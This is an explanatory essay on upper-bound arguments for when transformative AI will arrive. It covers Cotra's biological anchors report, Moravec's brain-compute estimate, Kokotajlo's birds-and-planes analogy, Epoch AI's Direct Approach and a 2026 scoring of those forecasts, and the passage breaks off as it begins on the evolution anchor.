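# Upper-bound arguments about when transformative AI will arrive

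## What an upper-bound construction is and how it yields a date

An upper-bound argument sets a latest plausible date for some achievement, usually transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, for example by automating most research. The arguer describes a method that is expensive but would probably work, then estimates when somebody could afford it. Such methods include training an artificial neural network as large as a human brain, copying a particular brain in software, and simulating the evolution of animal nervous systems. The arguer need not expect AI to arrive by the method described. If somebody finds a cheaper method first, AI comes sooner, and the date still holds as a limit.

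An upper-bound construction describes a method that would produce transformative AI and estimates its price. It yields a date by projecting when someone could pay that price. The best-known example is the biological anchors report, which Ajeya Cotra drafted in 2020 for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In its main version, as Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* explains it, the method is to train a network ten times the size of a human brain, by trial and error, on the hardest tasks people do. Extrapolating from the training costs of existing models put the price in 2021 at around a million trillion dollars, far more than the wealth of the world. The projected date is when computing becomes cheap enough for the price to fall within growing budgets, which Cotra allowed to reach a trillion dollars and beyond.

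If one method requires an amount of resources C, then the method that requires the least needs C or less, even if nobody knows what that method is.

Discussions of these arguments tend to confuse four claims. An existence proof is an example showing that something is possible, as the human brain does for general intelligence, but it doesn't show how to build the thing or what resources that would take. An upper bound on resources requires a procedure that someone could carry out and a figure for what it would consume. An upper bound on the date also requires a forecast of budgets, so someone can accept that 10^30 operations would be enough and still have no view about which decade transformative AI will arrive in. A best estimate is the date a forecaster would bet on after weighing every route, including those nobody has thought of yet.

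Readers' most common mistake is to treat a bound on the date as a best estimate. Holden Karnofsky addresses this mistake in a second essay, *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He contrasts Cotra's method, which leaves out influences that will almost certainly matter, with a climate model, which combines every major influence into one predicted temperature. Karnofsky doubts that anyone will build transformative AI in one giant run of blind trial and error. He expects narrow systems to earn money, attract data and talent, and broaden until some combination of them automates enough of science.

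Scoring a forecast depends on whether it was a best estimate or an upper bound. Cotra's report gave even odds of transformative AI by about 2055, a date that now looks too late according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten. A date that is too late is an error in a best estimate but is consistent with an upper bound. People may be tempted to relabel every forecast that came out too late as a bound, so it matters what the forecaster claimed at the time.

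### The units and the arithmetic

Forecasters measure computation in FLOP. One FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication, and speed is measured in FLOP per second. A chip that performs 10^15 FLOP per second performs about 8.6×10^19 FLOP in a day. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that the largest known training run, for the model Grok 4, used about 5×10^26 FLOP, which would take such a chip nearly six million days. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 10^24 and 10^30 are six orders of magnitude apart.

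Budgets in FLOP grow because chips improve and companies spend more. Programmers also find ways to get the same result from less computation, which is called algorithmic progress. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold a year for it. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates about sixfold, meaning that each year a given capability takes about a sixth of the training compute it took the year before.

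Effective compute combines training compute and algorithmic progress in one number. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, write it as the product AC, where C is training compute in FLOP and A is a multiplier for better algorithms. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, multiply yearly growth factors of 1.5 for hardware, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithms to get 11.25, which they round down to tenfold a year.

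Now take an invented case. Engineers know a procedure that does some task for 10^30 FLOP, and the richest laboratory can afford 10^24 today. If affordable compute grows by a factor g each year, the wait in years is

$$t = \frac{\log_{10}(10^{30}/10^{24})}{\log_{10} g} = \frac{6}{\log_{10} g}$$

The wait is 6 years at tenfold growth. It is 12.6 years at threefold growth, because the base-10 logarithm of 3 is about 0.477. Changing the price gives the following waits.

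| Price of the procedure | Wait at threefold growth | Wait at tenfold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 10^28 FLOP | 8.4 years | 4 years |
| 10^30 FLOP | 12.6 years | 6 years |
| 10^33 FLOP | 18.9 years | 9 years |

A thousandfold error in the estimated compute requirement, from 10^30 to 10^33, shifts the date by only three years at tenfold annual growth and by a little over six at threefold. This is why people are willing to derive dates from compute estimates that could be wrong by several orders of magnitude. The assumed growth rate deserves more suspicion, since lowering it from tenfold to threefold roughly doubles every wait in the table.

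Researchers measure algorithmic progress on the systems they already build, mostly language models and image classifiers, but a program that reran evolution would gain only from better ways of rerunning evolution. Even within neural networks, the gains may not carry over. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) attributes a factor of 2,700 in the 6,930-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023 to changes whose benefit depends on scale, which leaves a factor of about 2.6 from changes that would help at any size. A forecaster who uses the tenfold column for a fixed procedure may therefore be counting improvements that the procedure can't use. If only hardware and investment count, the rate from Genewein and colleagues falls to 3.75-fold, and the wait for 10^30 FLOP rises to about ten and a half years.

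### Four ways the inference can fail

All of the failures below push the date later.

The procedure may not work. Karnofsky allows that some tasks may be impossible to learn through any amount of trial and error, in which case 10^30 FLOP would not be enough, whatever the growth rate. Nobody has run the big procedures, so most bounds in this field are soft upper bounds, which probably hold but rest on assumptions that could turn out false.

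The construction may leave out a requirement, because an estimate in FLOP covers only computation. As Karnofsky points out, a laboratory also has to hire researchers, run experiments, and find a way to give the system an enormous number of tries at the task, which could prove prohibitively hard. If one try means running a real experiment for a month, faster chips won't make the experiment any shorter. The six years in the example also leave out the duration of the run itself, because they end on the day the laboratory can afford to start it.

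Growth in training compute may stop, because most of it comes from rising spending, and spending has a ceiling. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 and the cost of training 3.5-fold, while the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has grown only about 1.49-fold a year. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic was spending close to $40 billion on computing at an annual rate in the third quarter of 2026, with growth of fourfold a year. Three more years at that pace would take one company past $2.5 trillion a year, but by Epoch AI's account, total capital spending on AI is only now approaching $1 trillion. Longer training runs have supplied about a third of the scaling since 2018, and Epoch AI expects them to reach an economic limit of about nine months around 2027.

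Suppose, in the invented case, that threefold growth lasts five years and that after this only chip prices improve, at 1.49-fold. The wait goes from 12.6 years to about 26. Better algorithms might not fill the gap, because researchers need computing power to find them. Whitfill and colleagues model the growth of the multiplier A as

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta} E^{\lambda}$$

where E is the compute that researchers spend on experiments and β and λ are positive constants. In the long run A then grows at λ/β times the growth rate of E, so a slowdown in computing eventually becomes a slowdown in algorithms as well.

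Finally, even if a company can afford a trillion-dollar training run, it may not think the run is worth a trillion dollars. It might also have the money but hold back because it has agreed to limits with other companies. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, discusses one such proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Laboratories would adopt common limits based partly on how well their raw models predict text, and would not cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their systems well enough.

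### Birds, the *New York Times* and the Wright brothers

Powered flight shows how easily people confuse these claims. Birds were an existence proof that everyone had seen. On 7 October 1903, a flying machine built by Samuel Langley, the secretary of the Smithsonian Institution, fell into the Potomac after leaving its launching ramp. Two days later, the *New York Times* published an editorial titled "Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly". Its famous forecast comes from a short calculation, which appears in the full text transcribed by a forum user, AernaLingus.

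The writer estimated that a bird with rudimentary wings might need a thousand years to become able to fly easily, and that one starting with no wings might need ten thousand. Mathematicians and mechanics might produce a real flying machine in "from one million to ten million years". Both ends of that range are a thousand times the bird's figures. The editorial doesn't derive the factor of a thousand and only gives reasons why it should be greater than one. The writer thought that a bird assists its own development by trying to fly, whereas wood and iron are passive, and that the inventor starts with worse materials. The two starting figures are also guesses, and they are far too small, since flight took millions of years to evolve.

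As an upper bound, "at most ten million years" was true. The Wright brothers flew 69 days after the editorial appeared, according to *The New York Times Said Machines Wouldn't Fly For A Million Years* (Funnell, 2025). But the writer didn't use the number as an upper bound. The editorial ends by suggesting that "effort might be employed more profitably" elsewhere, which follows only if flight is remote, and an upper bound of ten million years doesn't rule out flight within months.

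The editorial also didn't derive its number from a construction. Someone in 1903 could have proposed building a batch of gliders, keeping the ones that travel farthest, varying them and repeating, with the total cost worked out from the price of each glider. Variation and selection produced birds, and people can use both along with mathematics, so there is a decent case that they would need no more rounds than nature did. The writer instead treated evolution's time as a minimum for human engineers, and then assumed they would be a thousand times slower.

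(The editorial does contain a better argument. Langley's equations might have been correct, the writer allowed, and the workshop unable to build the machine as precisely as he had calculated it. That is a claim about something flight requires and engineers lacked, which is at least the right kind of reason for pessimism.)

Daniel Kokotajlo's January 2021 essay *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* criticizes the modern form of the editorial's reasoning, which holds that transformative AI must be far off because the brain has some property, such as learning from very little data, that evolution took ages to produce and engineers cannot reproduce. Kokotajlo asks the reader to imagine that a simple network ten times the size of a brain, trained ten times as long, would be enough. He thinks brains would look the same in that world. A brain ten times larger would use ten times the energy and would hardly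 fit through the birth canal, and a childhood ten times longer would give an animal many more chances to be eaten. Evolution could find intricate refinements with almost no extra testing, because it was already testing millions of individuals over millions of generations. We would therefore see a complicated, efficient and baffling brain whether or not a crude design works, so seeing one is almost no evidence either way.

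Kokotajlo's argument matters for the first of the three steps, describing a procedure, because the procedure can work even if it is wasteful and crude. But the argument doesn't show what resources the procedure would need, or prove that any particular crude design would succeed.

Kokotajlo looked to engines for evidence. Before he had any data, he guessed that flight depended mainly on how much power an engine delivers per unit of weight, and that aeroplanes would have come soon after engines matched bird muscle on this measure. His research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, then collected figures for historical engines, which did match birds at about the time of the Wrights' flight. Kokotajlo concludes that insight and experiment determined who invented the aeroplane, but engines determined the decade in which it was invented. He acknowledges that many early engines lack figures, that many of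 the steam eng
 weights include the whole locomotive, and that the figure for birds comes from one species.

I would put more weight on a different difficulty, if the Wrights' own account is a guide.

In a 1901 lecture quoted in *The Wright Brothers*, Wilbur Wright said that people already knew how to build engines light and powerful enough for flight, and that the unsolved problem was how to balance and steer. The brothers solved it within about two years. This fits Kokotajlo's expectation that the details take a few years once the main variable is in place, but a forecast based on engine power alone could not have shown that the solution would take two years rather than thirty.

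Kokotajlo's illustration of brute force has the same weakness. He wrote that with engines a hundred times stronger, a very simple craft would work, such as a U-shaped frame with rotors at its tips and a low centre of gravity to keep it steady. He later conceded that a low centre of gravity does not steady such a craft, so more power would not have removed the need to understand control.

Flight is also a single case, which people remember because it succeeded. Nuclear fusion is a less encouraging one. Stars show that fusion is possible, and physicists have long known the temperatures and pressures it requires, but after decades of work no power station runs on it. Kokotajlo himself calls the example of birds and planes weak evidence and asks for a study of other inventions that have a counterpart in nature.

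Kokotajlo also said that, to make a sound version of the pessimistic argument, an objector has to show that transformative AI needs the property in question and that researchers won't find it soon after they have networks of sufficient size and training. His example was learning from little data. Running a company or designing new chips offers few chances to practise, so a slow learner might never become good at it. Researchers have tried for decades to build faster learners, and larger networks, though they improve, might still fall short of people. Kokotajlo thought this was a good argument but was not persuaded. He suspected that someone in 1895 could have argued just as plausibly from birds' energy efficiency or their control in the air. Aeroplanes turned out not to need that efficiency, and the control they did need proved easier to achieve than it had looked.

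## Training a network the size of a brain: the forecasts of 1988 and 2020 and how they fared

Forecasters have long compared computers with the brain, since the brain's computing power is enough for one general intelligence to think in real time. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made the best-known early forecast of this kind in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He estimated that a brain performs about 10^13 operations per second and projected when computers would reach that speed.

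### Moravec's estimate from the retina

Moravec estimated the brain's computing power by taking a piece of nervous tissue whose function engineers could already imitate and scaling up by size. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) gives the calculation with revised figures. About ten times a second, a retina turns an image into about a million signals, each indicating an edge or a movement in one small patch. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so a computer would match the retina at 10^6 × 10 × 100 = 10^9 instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10^14 instructions per second, ten times the figure in Moravec's 1988 book.

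The scaling assumes that the rest of the brain computes about as densely as the retina, and that programmers could replace whole assemblies of neurons with efficient code. As a check, Moravec pointed to the chess computer Deep Blue, which had just beaten Garry Kasparov with about a thirtieth of the computing power Moravec attributed to a brain. He thought Kasparov could plausibly apply a thirtieth of his brain to chess. But nobody had measured that fraction, and a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

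In 1988 Moravec projected that a $10 million supercomputer would reach 10^13 operations per second before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. People still disagree about when he expected human-level AI. In a 2021 critique of forecasts from biology, Eliezer Yudkowsky took the date to be 2010 and counted the forecast as a failure. Others point to a heading in Moravec's book that puts human equivalence 40 years away, in 2028, and to a passage where he expects robots to surpass people in every important way within about 50 years. Moravec may have meant the heading to apply only to hardware.

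The later date fits his reasoning better. Moravec thought that AI advances with the computers ordinary researchers can afford. In 1998 he wrote that nobody would tie up a twenty-million-dollar machine to imitate one person when millions of real people were available for much less. (That essay can't prove what he meant ten years earlier, since he may have changed his mind in between.)

On either reading, Moravec estimated the computation needed to run a mind but not the computation needed to create one. A computer as fast as a brain can run a human-level program only if somebody supplies the program. He expected factories to train robots on computers perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the robots' own and then copy the result into every robot, but he never estimated how much computation the training would take. Cotra's middle estimate for training, which the next part explains, is 3×10^34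 FLOP. A machine running at 10^13 operations per second would need about a hundred trillion years to do that much computation.

The hardware arrived earlier than forecast. In 2017, Nvidia's GTX 1080 Ti, a $699 graphics card, exceeded 10^13 operations per second, but no human-level program existed then to run on it.

### What a brain-sized network would cost to train

In a 2021 interview with the podcaster Daniel Filan, Cotra said that the older forecasts went wrong by ignoring how hard it is to find the program once the computer exists. Her own report is an attempt to price that search. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, asks how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with the algorithms of 2020, and answers with a product:

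$$\text{training FLOP} = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}$$

F is the computation the model performs per subjective second. A subjective second is the time the model needs to take in as much information as a person does in one second. H is the horizon, the number of subjective seconds in one try at the task. The last term is the number of tries, which grows with P, the number of parameters (adjustable numbers) in the network. K and α are constants that researchers estimate from existing models.

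To find F, Cotra started from a brain study by her colleague Joe Carlsmith. A brain has between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons. Each fires about once a second, and a computer might need one to ten FLOP to reproduce each firing. That gives a central figure of about 10^15 FLOP per second. Neurons may do complicated things internally, but there are about a thousand times fewer of them than synapses, so they would dominate the total only if each computed over a thousand times as much as a synapse. Some people object that the brain is too poorly understood for such arithmetic, and Cotra accepts that the figure could be wrong by a couple of orders of magnitude.

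She then raised it to 10^16. A transformative model could be somewhat less capable than a person, which might save a factor of ten. On the other hand, engineers' designs tend to be worse than nature's by a couple of orders of magnitude. Cameras, for instance, are bulkier than eyes, have fewer effective pixels and cost more energy to make. (The comparison depends on the measure: solar panels convert sunlight better than leaves do but are far more expensive to manufacture.)

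Existing networks perform roughly 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter per input, and a model that kept up with human speech and reactions would process 0.1 to 10 inputs per second. Cotra settled on about 30 FLOP per parameter per second, so a model running at 10^16 FLOP per second would have about 3×10^14 parameters.

Theory and experiments with language models both suggest that the number of training examples needed grows nearly in proportion to the number of parameters. Cotra's middle scenario requires about 10^14 examples, or one for every three parameters. Researchers had checked the trend only up to GPT-3, which has 1.75×10^11 parameters, so she was extrapolating it to a model about 1,700 times larger.

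The horizon is the biggest source of uncertainty. For a language model that predicts the next word, a try lasts a fraction of a second. For a program learning the strategy game StarCraft, a try might be a ten-minute match that ends in a win or a loss. If the task is to learn a profession, months could pass before anyone can tell whether a small change to the network made it better. In the extreme case, a try is an animal's whole life, and the only feedback is whether it reproduced. Cotra treated horizons from one second to several years as plausible.

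Most real tasks mix skills that play out over different times, and she considered three ways they might combine. First, learning to predict the next word might teach nearly everything, so that long tasks need only a little extra practice. Second, a small share of long tries might account for most of the compute. If one try in a hundred lasts a year, the average is already more than three days. Third, each longer timescale might need only a fixed fraction of the remaining data. In her version, using 80% of the data at each step on the shortest remaining timescale gives an average horizon of 15 minutes, and using 20% gives more than four years. A modest disagreement about how well short lessons carry over to long tasks can therefore change the compute required by a factor of more than a hundred thousand.

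Cotra divided the range into short, medium and long horizons, and used a log-uniform distribution within each, so that every order of magnitude was equally likely. She added three anchors that estimate the computation in other ways. The prices below assume about 10^17 FLOP per dollar, the rate implied by her figures for AlphaStar, a StarCraft program that took about 10^23 FLOP and $1 million to train.

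| Anchor | What determines the amount | Median FLOP | Price in 2020 | Weight | Chance that this or a cheaper anchor is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computation in one human upbringing, with an allowance for inefficiency | 10^28 | $10^11 | 5% | 5% |
| Short horizon | Tries of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^31 | $10^14 | 20% | 25% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes, with tries of 1 to 32 years | 3×10^33 | $3×10^16 | 10% | 35% |
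| Medium horizon | Tries of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3×10^34 | $3×10^17 | 30% | 65% |
| Long horizon | Tries of 12 days to 32 years | 10^38 | $10^21 | 15% | 80% |
| Evolution | All the computation by animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | $10^24 | 10% | 90% |

Cotra assigned the last 10% to the possibility that even the computation in the evolution anchor would not be enough. The weights are judgments, and most of her critics attacked them rather than the medians. When she weighted every anchor equally, the median date barely moved, but the chance of transformative AI within five or ten years changed substantially.

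### Which of the anchors are constructions

An upper-bound construction needs a method that somebody could carry out, and on this test the anchors differ a great deal.

The lifetime anchor assumes that researchers can write a learning algorithm as good as an infant's. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP per second for 10^9 seconds, about 32 years, performs 10^24 FLOP, which would have cost about $10 million in 2019. Cotra multiplied this estimate by about a thousand because human designs are less efficient. She then reduced the probability of the outcomes requiring the least computation, reasoning that if so little were enough, some rich company would already have trained a transformative model.

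*Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* disputes both adjustments. Companies can't run an algorithm that nobody has discovered, so their failure to do it is little evidence of how much compute it would need. And Carlsmith's figure is already in FLOP on ordinary chips, so a further penalty for engineers' inefficiency counts the same inefficiency twice. In the essay's example, simulating a brain at 10^15 FLOP per second might take 200 kilowatts, against about 20 watts for the real one. It would be absurd to multiply 200 kilowatts by another thousand because machines in general waste more energy than animals.

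Both are good reasons to take the lifetime anchor more seriously as a guess, but they can't make it an upper bound, because it estimates the compute needed to run an unknown algorithm rather than any existing method. The genome anchor has a similar problem. It requires a network with only 7.5×10^8 parameters, each used in millions of operations at every step, and in 2020 nobody knew how to build one that worked.

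The long-horizon anchor comes much closer to a construction. Engineers would take the kind of network they already build, make it very large, and train it on whole projects that last months or years, with no shortcuts. Cotra thought there was about an 80% chance that this, or something that needed less computation, would work with 2020 algorithms. She could see how someone might put the chance at a third, but not much lower. The procedure could still fail if training got stuck on poor solutions, or if the model had to be far larger than she assumed.

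Training could also take too long, because each attempt at a one-year task takes a simulated year. Experiments suggest that a model learning from 100 million examples can often process 100,000 at a time, so that it makes only a thousand successive adjustments. An agent running a thousand times faster than a person would complete a one-year attempt in about nine hours, and a thousand successive rounds would take a year. Cotra was fairly confident that training on the shorter horizons would take a reasonable amount of time, but much less sure about the longest ones.

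### From a price to a date near 2050

To convert prices into dates, Cotra projected three trends. The price of computation would halve about every two and a half years and level off after falling by six orders of magnitude. Spending on a single training run would reach $1 billion by about 2025, then double every two to two and a half years, up to a cap of 1% of the largest economy's output. Algorithmic progress would halve the required computation every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor.

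For the medium-horizon anchor, better algorithms would cut the training requirement from 3×10^34 FLOP to about 5×10^33 by 2025. A billion dollars would then buy about 4×10^26 FLOP, which is seven orders of magnitude too little. If computation gets cheaper, budgets grow and algorithms improve at Cotra's rates, the gap shrinks by a factor of about 2.5 a year, and somebody can afford the training run in the early 2040s. The anchors that require more computation, and the possibility that none of the anchors is high enough, move the overall median to about 2050.

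Reasonable changes to the inputs greatly changed the probability of transformative AI in the early years. According to *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, Cotra put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 18% on her best guesses, 2% on her conservative inputs and 45% on her aggressive ones. When Filan asked how much the assumption about spending mattered, Cotra tried several values in her spreadsheet and concluded that "basically everything is a big deal".

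In a summary of the report, Epoch AI calls the date of the brute-force route a "soft upper bound". Cotra and Karnofsky describe the result similarly. Cotra told Filan that transformative AI could come before her date, such as if many specialized models together transformed the economy, or after it, if the right data and practice environments were missing. Karnofsky thinks the estimate is more likely to be too late than too early. He finds it hard to rule out that ingenuity will produce transformative AI far more efficiently than brute force, and also thinks Cotra's treatment of horizons makes training look too expensive.

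The median of 2050 is a weaker bound than it may look, because Cotra got it by averaging over anchors, some of which depend on algorithms nobody has. A date backed by a method that would probably work has to come from the long-horizon or evolution anchor, and on her trends those training runs become affordable later in the century, if at all.

### The Direct Approach: text that no reader can tell from a human's

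In 2023 Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI proposed a bound, the Direct Approach, that doesn't require an estimate of the brain or a guess about horizons. Suppose a language model writes scientific papers that even a very good judge can't distinguish from papers by scientists. Such a model could do the work that goes into writing papers, so the cost of training it is an upper bound on the cost of automating that work. The actual cost could be lower, because a cheaper model might be just as useful even if its writing were obviously a machine's.

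The calculation starts from a model's prediction error, the average surprise at each token, or piece of a word. Some of this surprise is unavoidable, because people aren't fully predictable. The rest, which we can call δ, measures how far the model's writing habits differ from a human writer's. A perfect judge who reads a text gains on average δ units of evidence from each token. To reach odds of R to 1 about who wrote it, the judge needs about

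$$n = \frac{\ln R}{\delta}$$

tokens. Scaling laws, the curves that relate prediction error to training compute, then show how much compute would push δ low enough for the judge to need more text than a whole paper contains.

Suppose δ is 0.2 after 10^24 FLOP and falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15. These round numbers are close to those for Chinchilla, a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022. A perfect judge who wants odds of 100 to 1 then needs about 23 tokens, roughly a sentence. For the judge to need a whole paper of 10,000 tokens, δ must fall to 0.00046, which takes about 4×10^41 FLOP, more than Cotra's evolution anchor. Human readers are not perfect judges, and if they need 50 times as much text to reach the same confidence, the compute required falls to about 2×10^30 FLOP.

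As the illustration shows, the answer depends heavily on Barnett and Besiroglu's allowance for slow human judges. It depends almost as much on the unavoidable part of the error, which researchers can only infer from the shape of the curve. When δ is tiny, a small mistake about that part changes the compute by orders of magnitude. The answer also assumes that the curve holds far beyond any model trained so far.

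In addition, the judge tests only a model's writing. A model that had learned to write scientific papers perfectly would still need someone to run the experiments they report. The Direct Approach is therefore most convincing for work whose whole product is text, such as mathematics or programming.

### The 2026 scorecard

Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten essay *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published six years after Cotra's draft, compared the draft's inputs with what had happened. It drew on a 2025 report card by John Crox, based on Epoch AI's measurements. Cotra's forecast implied that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold. Raw training compute alone grew 3.6-fold a year, and algorithms became about three times as efficient each year, while Cotra had expected about 1.3 times. Her estimates of spending and chip prices were close, but she did not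 account for training runs getting longer.

Algorithms account for about three quarters of the shortfall, measured in orders of magnitude. GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP to train, so the medium-horizon anchor was 11.5 orders of magnitude away in 2020. Covering that distance takes about 21 years at 3.6-fold annual growth and about 11 years at 10.7-fold.

Cotra's figure for algorithms came mainly from one paper, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. They measured how much computation later designs needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. By 2019 the best design needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, which means the amount required had halved about every 16 months. For comparison, they noted that software for a standard set of optimization problems had doubled in speed every 13 months over two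 decades.

Cotra then lowered the rate from 1.7 to 1.3. Image classification was a narrow problem with a clear score, and many researchers had worked on it directly. Nobody could yet measure progress on a transformative model, so she expected improvements to reach it only indirectly and more slowly. This adjustment accounts for about a third of the error on algorithms. Alexander attributes the rest, the gap between 1.7 and 3, to the choice of task. AlexNet's accuracy was an easy target by 2019, with most of the simple improvements already made, whereas designers of frontier models still had many left to find.

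This argument for caution was reasonable, but it pointed in the wrong direction. Cotra warned readers that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model. The blogger Nostalgebraist soon objected that this part deserved more effort, though his main target was her reliance on cheaper chips. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, Marius Hobbhahn proposed a faster rate, with a doubling every 1.3 to 1.6 years, or 1.5- to 1.7-fold growth a year. He saw the error and had two more years of data, but he still underestimated its size.

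The faster rate also weakens one of Cotra's defences. She told Filan that someone could have made nearly the same calculation in 1960 and reached about the same estimate of the computation required, since neither the brain nor the basic theory of learning has changed. But if algorithms have improved since 1960, the same estimate can't be right for both years. Cotra answered that her estimates were wide enough to absorb ten years of progress in either direction. At her rates, ten years of progress is a factor of perhaps 10 to 30. At threefold a year it is a factor of 59,000, which is enough to move a forecast from one anchor to another.

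In 2023 Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, published a successor to Cotra's model. His model, in which AI speeds up its own development, moved the median from 2053 to 2043. When Crox put Epoch AI's measured growth rates into it, the date became 2030.

Alexander takes this as a partial vindication of Cotra, arguing that the structure of her forecast was sound and one bad input made the answer wrong. The growth rates support that reading. The anchors are harder to score, because nobody will know how much computation was enough until someone has built a transformative model. Alexander says the short-horizon anchor has already failed, since AI systems can now do most tasks that take people seconds and have not transformed the world. This confuses the length of the tasks a system can do with the length of each attempt it learned from in training. Language models learned mostly by predicting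 the next word, and the evaluator METR has found that they can now complete software tasks that take people hours. If anything, that favours a short horizon, although developers have also begun to train models directly on longer tasks.

(Moravec, who ignored training altogether, may turn out to be closer than Cotra. If human-level AI arrives around 2028, two large errors will have helped him. He left out an enormous cost, and he didn't foresee that companies would spend billions of dollars on a single program.)

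### Did the method fail, or only an input?

A critic on the forum LessWrong rejected Alexander's verdict and argued that the method itself had failed. Rough estimates work when every step is roughly right. If each of five steps is off by about a factor of two, in random directions, the errors partly cancel and the result is typically off by less than a factor of five. But this fails when the estimator doesn't understand one of the steps at all, and nobody in 2020 understood how much computation intelligence requires. Averaging several anchors doesn't help if the process that produced them isn't based on facts. The critic compared Cotra to an economist whose growth forecast assigns a 10% probability to the Second Coming and another 10% to a visit from generous aliens, and argued that a prime minister would be right to distrust even the sensible-looking middle of that forecast.

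The critic's more concrete objection concerns test-time compute, the computation a model uses while it works on a problem. From 2024, developers found that models gave much better answers if they reasoned at length first. The critic estimated that GPT-5 used at most about ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation of GPT had used about a hundred times as much as the one before. Progress still sped up. Cotra's model had no term for test-time compute, and the critic saw its rise as exactly the kind of change that Yudkowsky had said such forecasts would miss.

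Alexander had considered the same change and thought it too small to matter across twelve orders of magnitude. A commenter on the reply added that a company pays for training once but for test-time compute with every use, and that long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person. On this view, the technique brought a gain worth about two years of progress, but gains can't continue at that pace.

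The objection weakens the forecast much more as a best estimate than as an upper bound. As a best estimate, Cotra's model should have left more room for improvements she couldn't name, and she gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many people now expect. The upper bound is less affected because test-time compute is an easier route, which would bring the date forward. The argument about ignorance does threaten the bound, because if nobody understands how much computation intelligence needs, 10^34 FLOP might be too little as easily as too much.

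The corrected date of 2030 is also weaker support for the method than it appears, because Crox knew what date people had come to expect by 2025, and a model with this many adjustable inputs can produce a wide range of dates. Kokotajlo's experience is better evidence. He recalls changing the inputs in Cotra's spreadsheet to values he found more plausible, around the time the report came out, and getting a median of about 2030. When asked why he didn't just admit that the intuition came first, he replied that, as far as he could tell, working with the model had changed his intuitions.

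### A 2026 training run in 2020 terms

Cotra stated her anchors as the FLOP required with the algorithms of 2020. Comparing a recent model with them therefore requires estimating how much computation those algorithms would have needed to produce it. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that his company had trained most of that year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 10^26 FLOP. The table converts 10^26 FLOP into its 2020 equivalent at four rates of algorithmic progress, compounded over six years.

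| Yearly gain from algorithms | Gain over six years | 10^26 FLOP in 2020 terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold (Cotra's forecast) | 5 | 5×10^26 |
| 1.7-fold (Hernandez and Brown) | 24 | 2×10^27 |
| 3-fold (the 2026 scorecard) | 729 | 7×10^28 |
| 6-fold (*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*) | 46,656 | 5×10^30 |

If algorithmic progress is threefold a year, such a model is equivalent to seven times the lifetime anchor. If it is sixfold, the model is equivalent to half the short-horizon anchor, a run that would have cost about $100 trillion in 2020. The medium-horizon anchor is about 400,000 times larger than the model at the threefold rate and about 6,000 times larger at the sixfold rate. If raw compute also kept growing 3.6-fold a year, developers would close that gap in about five and a half years at the threefold rate and about three years at the sixfold rate.

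These gains have already exceeded Cotra's limits. She assumed that better algorithms could reduce the short-horizon requirement by a factor of at most about 100 by the end of the century, and the medium-horizon requirement by at most about 1,000. Six years of improvement at threefold a year exceeds the first limit, and six years at sixfold a year exceeds both. She told Filan that she had very little to go on in choosing these limits.

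The conversion compounds a single rate over six years, though measured rates differ by period and task. It also assumes that gains on today's benchmarks are gains toward a transformative model, which Cotra doubted in 2020. Some of the gains may come from better training data rather than a better learning algorithm. And because the 10^26 figure covers only training, the conversion overstates the training algorithm's contribution when a model owes part of its ability to long reasoning.

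The most doubtful assumption is that 2020 algorithms could have produced a 2026 model with enough computation. Many algorithmic improvements save a larger share of the computation in larger training runs, so no single multiplier can be right for both small and large runs. For some abilities, the older methods may stop improving however long the run. In that case, no amount of computation with 2020 algorithms would match the 2026 model, and the distance to Cotra's anchors would be undefined.

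## Repeating evolution on a computer: how the largest bound is calculated

Evolution has already produced human intelligence, which makes it a different kind of evidence from an estimate of how much compute a very large neural network would need. Such an estimate won't persuade someone who doubts that neural networks can ever do research. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, criticizes the evolution anchor but says it matters to him because he thinks anyone who literally reran evolution would have a high chance of getting something as intelligent as people. The figure of about 10^41 FLOP is supposed to be the amount of compute needed to rerun it.

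### Two arguments from human evolution

Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers argued that if blind evolution could produce intelligence, engineers should be able to produce it too. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) splits this reasoning into two arguments.

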